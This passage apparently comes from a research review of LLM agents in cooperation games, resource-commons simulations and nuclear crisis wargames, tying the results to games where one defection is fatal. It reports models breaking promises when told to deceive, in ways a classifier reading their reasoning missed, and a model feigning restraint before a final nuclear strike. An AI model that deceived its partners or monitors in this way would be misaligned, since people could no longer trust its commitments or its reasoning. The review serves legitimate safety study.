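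In GovSim, returning the outsider's catch restores more of the lake if it happens before the fish breed. Suppose the outsider takes 40 tons and the other four agents take 10 each, leaving 20. If the vote returns the 40 tons before breeding, the lake refills to 100. If the catch comes back after breeding, the lake holds 80. If the group expels the outsider without recovering the catch, the lake holds 40, and the four remaining agents empty it the next month unless they cut their catches.

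Restitution therefore protects the lake by undoing the defection, even if it deters nobody. So it can't help in the one-strike game, where the defector's 5 points could in principle be transferred but no transfer would restart play.

### Leaders who speak before the first catch

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tests elections held before a defection, whereas votes on restitution come after one. At the start of each of six cycles, candidates with personas ranging from altruistic to competitive propose policies, the other agents vote, and everyone receives the winner's policy before fishing. The fish multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3, so a catch that is sustainable on average will leave fewer fish than the cycle began with about half the time.

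Across three models and 640 simulations, groups with elected leaders survived 128.6% longer than groups with no leader and caught 55.4% more. The comparison is confounded because an elected-leader group contains four candidates with personas, which is half the members in a group of eight. Some of these candidates are altruists who barely fish.

Groups with a fixed leader offer a better test, since only one member has a leader's persona. With 20 copies of GPT-4.1 and instructions to be truthful, the results over ten runs were:

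| Leadership | Average cycles survived, out of 6 | Runs that lasted all 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0% |
| Fixed, competitive | 1.5 | 10% |
| Fixed, prosocial | 6.0 | 100% |
| Elected | 5.6 | 90% |

With one prosocial leader, a group that had always collapsed in the first cycle never collapsed. This is the most encouraging result in the GovSim literature for games with a fatal first move, because the leader gives its advice before anyone can do damage. The leader alone sees the full catch figures, but that can't explain how the group gets through the first cycle, because it sees them only after each harvest.

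Elections helped mainly by protecting groups from bad leaders. Voters mostly chose prosocial and altruistic candidates, and competitive ones often received no votes. But when GPT-4o was allowed to deceive and the slate of candidates leaned towards self-interest, its groups lasted only 1.8 cycles on average.

### A lake that cannot feed everyone

In GovSim, an agent that catches nothing for a month loses only that month's income. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, introduced a version called GovSim-SelfGovern, in which each of five agents needs 7 units a round to survive. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and if those run out it leaves the game for good. The lake can still collapse too.

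After each harvest, the agents can write laws as short Python programs. A checker runs each proposal on a copy of the game and shows voters what would change. Laws that win a majority then run automatically every round. They can cap catches, fine offenders, move savings between agents or expel a member.

On three lakes, Rehm compared groups that could expel members with groups that could not, using eight models and five runs of each. The second and third lakes start with room for 100 units and then shrink. A group succeeded if it completed 12 rounds without anyone starving, even if it had expelled members.

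| Final capacity of the lake | Sustainable catch per round | Needs of five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5% | 5% |
| 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

On the large lake, the improvement is suggestive but no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models failed in opposite ways. Without laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 emptied the lake after 2.6 rounds on average and never completed a run, although it nearly always met the target in the collective-risk dilemma. With laws, it succeeded four times out of five. Mistral Large 3 never caught more than the lake could replace. Without laws, its groups always reached the twelfth round, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents were still alive, because the others had starved even though the lake could have fed all five.

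On the middle lake, the agents needed to use the early surplus to prepare for the later shortage, but groups with laws took more than half the lake's capacity in 53% of the rounds they completed, compared with 60% for groups without laws. Laws made the average run about one round longer, but only two of the 40 groups succeeded.

At its final size, the smallest lake can feed exactly four agents. The groups often recognized that someone would have to leave and drafted laws to expel members, but they almost never passed them. Of the 118 such proposals whose preview named the agents to be expelled, 91 would have expelled at least two at once, often including the agent who wrote the proposal. Only one of those 91 passed. It removed four agents, three of whom voted for it, and that group was the only one of the 40 to avoid starvation.

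Rehm tried three changes on this lake. A shared reserve of 100 units raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. The reserve was ample, since the shortage is only 7 units a round. Letting the models reason at length also raised the rate to 27.5%, but every successful group had expelled someone. Giving one agent the power to pass laws on its own raised the rate to 15%, but that improvement was not statistically significant.

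Timing may also have mattered. All seven groups that first expelled someone by round three succeeded, compared with only one of the six that waited until round six or later. As Rehm points out, groups healthy enough to act early might have survived anyway.

To find out why the agents rejected these laws, Rehm took one from a completed game and changed only when it took effect. Voters approved it 8% of the time when the preview named an agent who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen in a later round. They knew what they were approving, since two-thirds of those who saw a summary of the delayed version mentioned the removal in their explanations. An immediate removal that didn't name the agent still passed only 15% of the time, so the delay mattered more than the anonymity.

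A single added sentence could also reverse an agent's vote on its own removal. Under fatal scarcity, agents accepted removal 34% of the time without an added sentence, 91% after a reminder of their duty to the community, and 2.5% after a suggestion to act in their own interest. No one of these figures should be taken as evidence of a stable attitude to permanent harm. The effect of delay is more worrying for a game with a fatal defection, because it implies that a model may refuse to take an irreversible action immediately but still approve a rule that carries it out later.

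In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues also remove starved agents permanently, and they count the first removal as a collapse of the whole society. Their agents pay to punish others and lose wealth when punished, so a punishment can push a poor agent's wealth below zero and remove the agent from the game.

### Strategies written as code

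All these groups are small because every decision and conversation requires calls to a model. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided most of these calls by asking each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. The programs could play thousands of games against each other without calling a model again.

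Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies with a "Collective" attitude and 512 with a "Selfish" one for each of three games, using four synonyms for each attitude. Groups of 4 to 256 players played for 20 rounds. Players couldn't communicate, and saw only how many of the others had cooperated.

The commons game offers two choices. With a stock of *S* and *n* players, a cooperator takes *S*/(2*n*) and a defector takes twice as much. If *c* players cooperate, the stock left after the harvest is:

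*S*′ = *Sc*/(2*n*)

It then regrows, up to a capacity of *k*:

next stock = *S*′ + 2*S*′(1 − *S*′/*k*)

For four players who start with a full stock, the results are:

| Defectors | Left after the harvest | After regrowth | If the same number defect every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | Stays full |
| 1 | 37.5% | 84% | Settles at 44% |
| 2 | 25% | 63% | Below 5% by round 10 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 34% | Below 5% by round 4 |
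| 4 | 0% | 0% | Empty for ever |

A single defection is therefore recoverable. If everyone cooperates afterwards, the stock climbs from 84% to 91% and then 95%. Even after three defections in one round, it is back above 80% four rounds later. Cooperators here take a share of the stock instead of a fixed amount, so their catches shrink with it, whereas GovSim's lake would not recover if the agents resumed their old catches. The stock empties in a single round only if everybody defects. If each player makes the same choice every round, the equation implies that the stock survives when more than two-thirds of them cooperate and otherwise dwindles towards nothing.

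The threat of ruin hardly deters a lone defector in this game. At full stock, a cooperator earns 2 and a defector earns 4. In a group of four, a player who defects once early on gains 2, then loses about 0.7 in total from smaller catches while the stock recovers. The other three also lose about 0.7 each, so the defector gains overall even though the group as a whole loses. In the one-strike game, a patient player who defected would lose far more than it gained. Here, restraint has to come from something else, such as concern for the group or fear that the others will respond.

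The group does best if everyone cooperates for 19 rounds and defects in the last. Its total harvest is then 10.5 times the full stock, compared with 10 times if no one ever defects and just the full stock itself if everyone defects in round one. As in the one-strike game, emptying the resource in the last round does the group no harm. A test that counted defections, or checked whether the resource was intact at the end, would therefore mark the best possible play as a failure.

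Willis and colleagues found that the programs for this game responded mostly to the size of the stock and less to what the other players had done. Claude's Selfish strategies, for instance, started aggressively and tended to cooperate more in later rounds, when the stock was probably low. This approach is reasonable when a resource shrinks visibly before it runs out, but a program that waits for such a sign before cooperating would end the one-strike game in the first round. Wording was again a problem in the commons game, where the strategies that all three models wrote for the word "collective" were closer to the Selfish set than to the other Collective strategies.

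### What imitation does to large groups

The researchers then simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude, and who tend to copy users with higher payoffs. The copying rule is the one from the collective-risk simulations. After 2,000 generations, the averages over 100 runs were as follows, with welfare on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%):

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
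|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Commons | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Only the commons game has a shared resource that players can ruin. The public goods game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the group, and each round starts afresh. Unlike the version with savings and a deadline, the collective-risk game here lets players try again after a failed round. Everyone receives a benefit of 2 in any round in which at least half the players contribute. Collective strategies did badly in this game partly because too many of them contributed, when exactly half would have been best.

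In the commons, never defecting scores 95%, so a score of 91% is nearly as good. A group that scores 15% harvests about 2.4 times the full stock over 20 rounds, out of a possible 10.5 times.

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection sustains cooperation in small groups. By chance, some groups of four consist entirely of Collective users. If those groups do much better than the rest, others copy them, even though Collective users may earn less than Selfish ones within a mixed group. Large groups all have a similar mix of users, so none does well enough to stand out and be copied. If half the population always cooperated and half always defected, about 31% of groups of four would have more than two-thirds cooperators, enough to keep the stock alive, compared with about 0.4% of groups of 64.

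Lucky groupings probably don't fully explain the result. If they did, the result should weaken when each user plays more games before anyone copies, because good and bad luck would average out. But raising the number of games per user from 4 to 16 left welfare in small commons groups almost unchanged, at 90%.

Small groups also have a simpler advantage, because a defector in one reduces its own future catches. Against three players who always cooperate, a constant defector earns about 46 over 20 rounds, only a little more than the 40 it would earn by cooperating. Against 63 such players, it earns about 79.

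Much of the success in small groups also came from Gemini, whose users made up 84% of the final population in groups of four. Almost half of those users were Selfish. Gemini's strategies manage a small commons well whichever attitude the user asks for, but in groups of 64 even its Collective strategies achieved only 50% welfare among themselves. A developer who tested Gemini in groups of four would have had little reason to expect such low welfare in larger groups.

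### How many defectors ruin takes

These environments differ most in how much damage a single player can do:

| Environment | Fewest players who can cause ruin in one round | What milder overuse does |
|---|---|---|
| GovSim, five agents | One, by taking everything the others leave | One agent taking double its share empties the lake in month 3 |
| Elected leaders, eight agents | One | One agent taking double its share empties the lake in cycle 4, with average regrowth |
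| GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents | One, unless a law caps catches | At a capacity of 56, five agents taking only what they need empty the lake in round 3 |
| Willis and colleagues, four players | All four | One constant defector reduces the stock to 44%, and two nearly empty it |

(The middle column follows from the rules, and the right-hand column assumes that nobody else adjusts.)

GovSim's rules therefore allow a single fatal defection, but the published results seldom isolate one, because most of the early collapses came from several agents each taking somewhat too much. The rules also don't distinguish a harmless excess from a fatal one, since an agent that takes 11 tons and one that takes 60 have both exceeded their share.

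Survival rates are a poor guide to the one-strike game because they count groups that recover from overfishing as well as groups that never overfish. The groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini survived every run, even though GPT-4o-mini overfished in the first month. If any overfishing had been fatal, none of those groups would have reached the second month. The time until the first excessive catch would be a more relevant measure, and researchers could calculate it from existing records of play.

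A perfect record provides limited reassurance at this scale. In Curvo and colleagues' three standard runs, GPT-4-turbo never overfished in 180 catches. If the catches were independent, a model that overfished 1.65% of the time would still have a 5% chance of matching that record. If a single instance of overfishing were fatal, five such agents would have only a 37% chance of lasting 12 months. Copies of one model are unlikely to make mistakes independently, so the record is weaker evidence than it appears.

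## Language models in one-shot and short games

Experiments on single rounds, different kinds of ending and opening moves are more relevant to the one-strike game than average cooperation over a long game. A group that overfishes a lake or falls behind on a savings target usually has a few rounds to recover. Players have no such chance in a one-round game, or after the last round of a game with a known end. The first move also matters more than usual in the one-strike game.

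### One round and no future

Recent language models almost always defect when a game has a single round. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas:

- In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0.
- In a public goods game for three players, each gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. A lone free-rider gets 2.
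- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5 dollars. If the prices differ, both receive the lower one, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other.
- In a trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds. Investing and sharing pays 10 each, but an investor whose partner keeps everything gets 0 and the partner 20.

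The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. All except GPT-4o defected nearly every time, and most often every time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and contributed about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Switching off Gemini's reasoning made no real difference, so the free-riding that *Corrupted by Reasoning* found in reasoning models now also occurs in models without reasoning.

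The models were right to defect when they played a single round and were told to maximise their own points. The one-strike game, however, is a stag hunt if later rounds are worth enough. Tewolde and colleagues included a stag hunt as a check, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to find the better equilibrium, which is more worrying than their defection in a single round.

### Agreements made before the first move

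The same models cooperated much more when Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules around the dilemmas. Under repetition, each pair or group had an 80% chance of playing another round together after each one. Under reputation, players met new partners each round and saw what those partners had done before. In one version, they also saw the records of the partners' own earlier partners. Under mediation, players could hand their move to a third party whose plan everyone knew in advance. Under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on each player's actions.

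Each score below is an average across all four dilemmas, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

| Rule | All models equally common | After better earners spread |
|---|---|---|
| Single round, nothing added | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
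| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Mediation and contracts take effect before anyone moves, so they could still work when the first defection is unrecoverable. In both, every player proposed a design, the players voted on the proposals, and they then played under the winning one.

A contract can remove the dilemma. With the one-strike game's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 2.5. Defecting on a cooperator now brings 2.5, which is less than the 3 for cooperating, and cooperating with a defector also brings 2.5, which is more than the 1 for defecting. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the partner does, even in the last round. The payment has to be collectable after the game is ruined, so the players would probably need to leave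 a deposit. Restitution by vote is the same kind of transfer, but it comes too late in a fatal game, whereas a payment promised in advance can prevent the defection.

Mediation works less well. The usual mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. This removes fear as a reason to defect, since a delegator never ends up cooperating with a defector. But if the other player cooperates without delegating, the mediator still defects on them, which in the one-strike game ends a game both players wanted to continue.

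The models were fairly good at writing these agreements. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and players accepted the winning contract even more often. About 94% of the contracts proposed for the public goods game, and 81% of those for the prisoner's dilemma, would have made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. The trust game was harder, with success rates of 50% to 67% for every model but Claude. An average of 0.80 is good in a game that can be replayed, but it still leaves many failures, each of which would be permanent if a single defection were unrecoverable.

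If a single defection were unrecoverable, repetition would work less well than its score of 0.59 suggests, because that score includes groups that started badly and recovered. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, even though they had been told that play would probably continue. In the reputation versions of those two games, first-round defection rates ranged from 50% to 100% for every model except Gemini. If a defection removed the players from the game, reputation records also wouldn't help predict who was likely to defect next, because everyone still playing would have a clean record.

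### Known and uncertain endings

In theory, backward induction can unravel cooperation in a game with a known last round, but not in a game that might always continue. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested whether language models' play reflects this difference, using a design from Pedro Dal Bó's 2005 experiment with people. Some games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds. Others continued after each round with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, so they had the same average lengths as the fixed games.

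| Average length | People, known end | People, uncertain end | Models, known end | Models, uncertain end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 10% | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| 2 rounds | 10% | 27% | 21% | 38% |
| 4 rounds | 21% | 38% | 24% | 38% |

The figures are cooperation rates. People cooperated more when the game was likely to last longer, whereas the models cooperated more when the prompt mentioned a chance of continuing, even if that chance was zero. The top row shows one game described in two ways, and people treated both versions the same.

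Zheng and colleagues conclude that language models react to mention of a future without weighing how likely it is. Their model-by-model figures suggest a narrower conclusion, since the effect was large in two models and absent, on average, in the other four. In the top row, Claude 3.5 cooperated 37.5% of the time with a known end and 100% with a zero chance of continuing, while Claude 3.7 went from 25% to 62.5%. GPT-4o, o1 and two DeepSeek models averaged about 9% under both descriptions. Each model made only 32 decisions in each of those conditions, and all six are now well out of date.

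With these payoffs (100, 65, 35 and 10), the threat of permanent mutual defection can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 0.54. The models' average cooperation barely changed between chances of 0.5 and 0.75, although only the second meets this threshold. If a defection ended the game and left nothing, the threshold would drop to 0.35, so a model that cooperated regardless of the chance would be justified in both cases. But it would also lose points by cooperating when there was no chance of another round.

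In an earlier set of tournaments, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) varied the chance that a repeated prisoner's dilemma would end. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises the results from nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even where this proved disastrous, and Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. The models' written explanations discussed the time horizon and the opponent, but Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that such discussion is not proof that a model weighs the horizon correctly.

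### Whether defection creeps forward

People who play many ten-round games tend to learn to cooperate for most of the game and defect near the end. As they gain experience, their first defection comes earlier. In a game where a single defection is unrecoverable, this habit would do more harm as players gained experience.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same drift in five small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Five copies of a model formed a society in which every pair played a ten-round match, and this was repeated many times. The agents saw totals of earlier cooperation and defection but never knew whom they were facing. The researchers recorded the round in which each agent first defected in each match. A one-strike game would have ended at the earlier of the two agents' first defections.

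The agents did not clearly reproduce the human pattern. Some switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting, and others defected early for no obvious reason, so there was often no long run of cooperation for experience to shorten. An erratic defection in round two is as unrecoverable as a calculated one in round nine, so the lack of a clear human pattern is not reassuring.

Qwen3-8B's written reasoning shows where some of the defections came from. The model calculated that if its partner cooperates with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 4*p* + 1 for defecting and 3*p* for cooperating, so defecting is always better. This is correct for a single round but leaves out the later rounds, which in the one-strike game can be worth so much that even a small chance of a lasting partner justifies cooperating.

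Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, reminding the models that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. In the reasoning model, cooperation rose and the first defection came later. The effect was weak and inconsistent in the instruction-tuned model, which was trained to follow requests without a separate reasoning stage. The reasoning model apparently could account for later rounds but hadn't been doing so. A developer could easily add such a reminder, but it is a little worrying that a group's survival might depend on it.

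### Recovering from a probe

Much of what looks like stable cooperation in repeated games is successful repair. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied repair using Gemma-3-12B agents and the payoffs of the one-strike game. Each game lasted 30 rounds, but the agents believed that each round had a 70% chance of leading to another. In every round, each agent's choice had a 10% chance of flipping by accident, and its partner couldn't tell an accident from a decision. In half the games, the agents could send each other a one-sentence message every round.

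In one game without messages, two agents cooperated until round six, when one defected to test the other. The partner retaliated just as the first agent returned to cooperation, the first agent retaliated in turn, and the two stayed out of step. By round 20 each had decided that the other could not be brought back to cooperation, and both defected until the end. In a game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17, one wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18. The two games aren't a matched comparison, because the second pair was recovering from mutual defection rather than from one agent's test. On average, though, agents with no special instructions were also more likely to return to cooperation after mutual defection when they had messages (22%) than when they didn't (9%).

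If the first probe were fatal, the silent pair would have lasted six rounds and the talking pair no more than sixteen. Each message reached the partner only in time for the next round, so none could affect the opening move. With a 10% error rate, even two agents who always meant to cooperate would have about one chance in 550 of getting through 30 rounds without an accidental defection. A message sent before play starts might help in a game where one defection is fatal, but this experiment had none.

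Such a message would also have to be honest, because the first broken promise would end a fatal game. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, compared with about 1% for agents with no special instructions. A classifier trained on the agents' private written reasoning did no better than chance at detecting the deception. A classifier that read the network's internal activations separated kept promises from broken ones perfectly, although only 25 of the 1,261 promises in that test were sincere.

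### What a longer memory does

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that language models with longer memories often cooperate less. Seven models played four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round, and could see between zero and 80 earlier rounds. Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or above in the other 10. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two earlier rounds and 21% when it could see 80.

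The drop in cooperation came from what the history contained. When the researchers kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. Models often cooperated less when they wrote out their reasoning, apparently because they went through past defections one by one. In the game with the largest difference, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 7% of the time when it reasoned first.

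This problem can't arise within a one-strike game. A single defection ends play, so any history the players can see is an unbroken record of cooperation, the kind of history that the researchers had to invent. But an agent that remembers betrayals from ordinary games might defect on the first move of a one-strike game. Liu and colleagues' results give some reason to worry about this, though they didn't test it.

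The zero-memory condition is an unreliable guide to how models open a game, even though each round played without memory resembles a first move. Most of the models mostly defected in that condition. But Gemma-3-12B, which cooperated 3% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma with no memory, cooperated 100% of the time with a memory of one round, including on its opening move. A model's first move can evidently depend on whether it will have memory of earlier rounds as the game goes on. Researchers will therefore have to measure opening moves directly to learn how models start a game in which a single defection is unrecoverable.

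### Training on a shared reward

These experiments changed little about the models except their prompts. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in teams. Up to nine copies act as a small company, with a chief executive that hires specialists, and every copy receives the same reward for the company's result. The researchers then took versions of the model from ten points in training and ran each 30 times through games outside its training.

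Cooperation rose and fell as the model trained for a shared reward. In a public goods game, players contributed about half of what they had at step 50 of training, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and about half again by step 200. Agents at every stage opened generously, but from step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the final round in 71% of runs, compared with 23% at step 100. Qwen similarly tended to skip the last payment in the collective-risk game. When players in the public goods game could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

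The stag hunt is closer to the one-strike game, and cooperation declined more steadily in it. Eight agents each chose between a safe payoff of 4 and a hunt that succeeded only if at least six joined. Over training, the share choosing the hunt fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful hunts out of three fell from 2.97 to 1.47. If each agent had independently chosen the hunt 56% of the time, about a quarter of the hunts would have succeeded, but about half did. The average therefore probably combines groups that kept cooperating with groups whose members gave up together.

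The agents seem to have been motivated by fear rather than greed, and fear is the motive that remains in the one-strike game. Almost all of their reasoning came to mention the safety of the guaranteed payoff, while talk of self-interest did not increase. Some of the caution was a response to earlier failures, since agents pointed out that too few had joined the previous hunt. First-round choices alone would therefore be better evidence about a game with no second hunt.

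One scenario did involve permanent loss. Eight crew members were running out of air, and two had to leave, to near-certain death, for the other six to live. In the 270 runs of versions up to step 190, enough of them always left in time. At step 200, two of the 30 runs ended with the air gone and six or seven agents still aboard. The agents had drawn lots, but the result wasn't binding. Most of those chosen declined to leave, and the group kept deferring to one another until day seven. These two failures are weak evidence of a change at step 200, because two failures spread at random among the ten versions would land in the same one about a tenth of the time.

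Zarov and colleagues also had to decide how heavily to penalise ruin during training. In their trading environments, they started from the Kelly criterion, which maximises the average logarithm of wealth and so treats losing everything as infinitely bad. They replaced it with a version that caps the penalty, making ruin very bad but finite. After ruin, the next run starts with a new bankroll.

### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

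Payne's 2026 simulation provides evidence about horizons from two-player games in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led nuclear-armed states. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then simultaneously chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the actions on a scale where 450 means using tactical nuclear weapons, 850 threatening a strategic strike and 1,000 all-out war. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline.

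| | Open-ended | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's wins | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2's wins | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini's wins | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's typical (median) peak escalation | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2's games with tactical nuclear use or worse | 17% | 100% |
| Average length in turns | 21.6 | 11.1 |

(The wins exclude three games that models played against themselves.) GPT-5.2 changed most between games without a deadline and games with one. Without a deadline it was restrained, and its opponents learned to take advantage of this. With a deadline, it could show the same restraint for most of the game and then attack. In one game it spent 18 turns building a reputation for doing less than it threatened, then launched a large nuclear attack on the last turn, just after Gemini had cited that reputation in predicting a conventional move. The earlier turns were poor evidence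 of what GPT-5.2 would do on the last one, because each of them had been followed by more play.

The deadline may not be the only cause of the difference in behavior. As Payne acknowledges, the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so the games with a deadline also had different stories, including a regime fighting for survival and a fear of being struck first. Running the same crisis with and without a final turn would separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. There were also only 21 games, and GPT-5.2's record without a deadline comes from just four games against other models.

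All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, by turn four of the first-strike scenario. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but the paper is inconsistent about how. According to the main text, GPT-5.2 chose actions at 725 and 950, and the simulation's random accidents, which occasionally replace a move with a more extreme one, raised both to 1,000, the level of all-out war. The footnotes describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice. If the main text is right, these two episodes show how a single small error can be fatal when a player deliberately escalates close to all-out war.

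Unlike the one-strike game, each of these games produced a winner, so a player could gain by destroying the other, and a player who was losing as the deadline approached had little left to protect. That makes them closer to games of elimination. No model chose any of the eight concession options. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

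The models may not have treated the stakes as real. A model that recognises a war game may try to win it, as a person playing a board game might, and its choices would then be weak evidence of what it would do with actual weapons. GPT-5.2's insistence that its strikes were limited to military targets doesn't settle whether it took the stakes as real, because a fictional leader would say that too.

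The objection weakens conclusions about the absolute level of violence more than it weakens the comparison between the two kinds of game. If the models discounted the fiction equally in both, a difference would still need another explanation, although a deadline may itself make a scenario seem more like a game. The objection also applies to experiments that do not involve nuclear war. Zheng and colleagues told their models that they were undergraduates at UCLA, and no model in any of these experiments could spend the points it earned. The models gave up nothing real by cooperating, so their cooperation is as hard to extrapolate from as their nuclear strikes.
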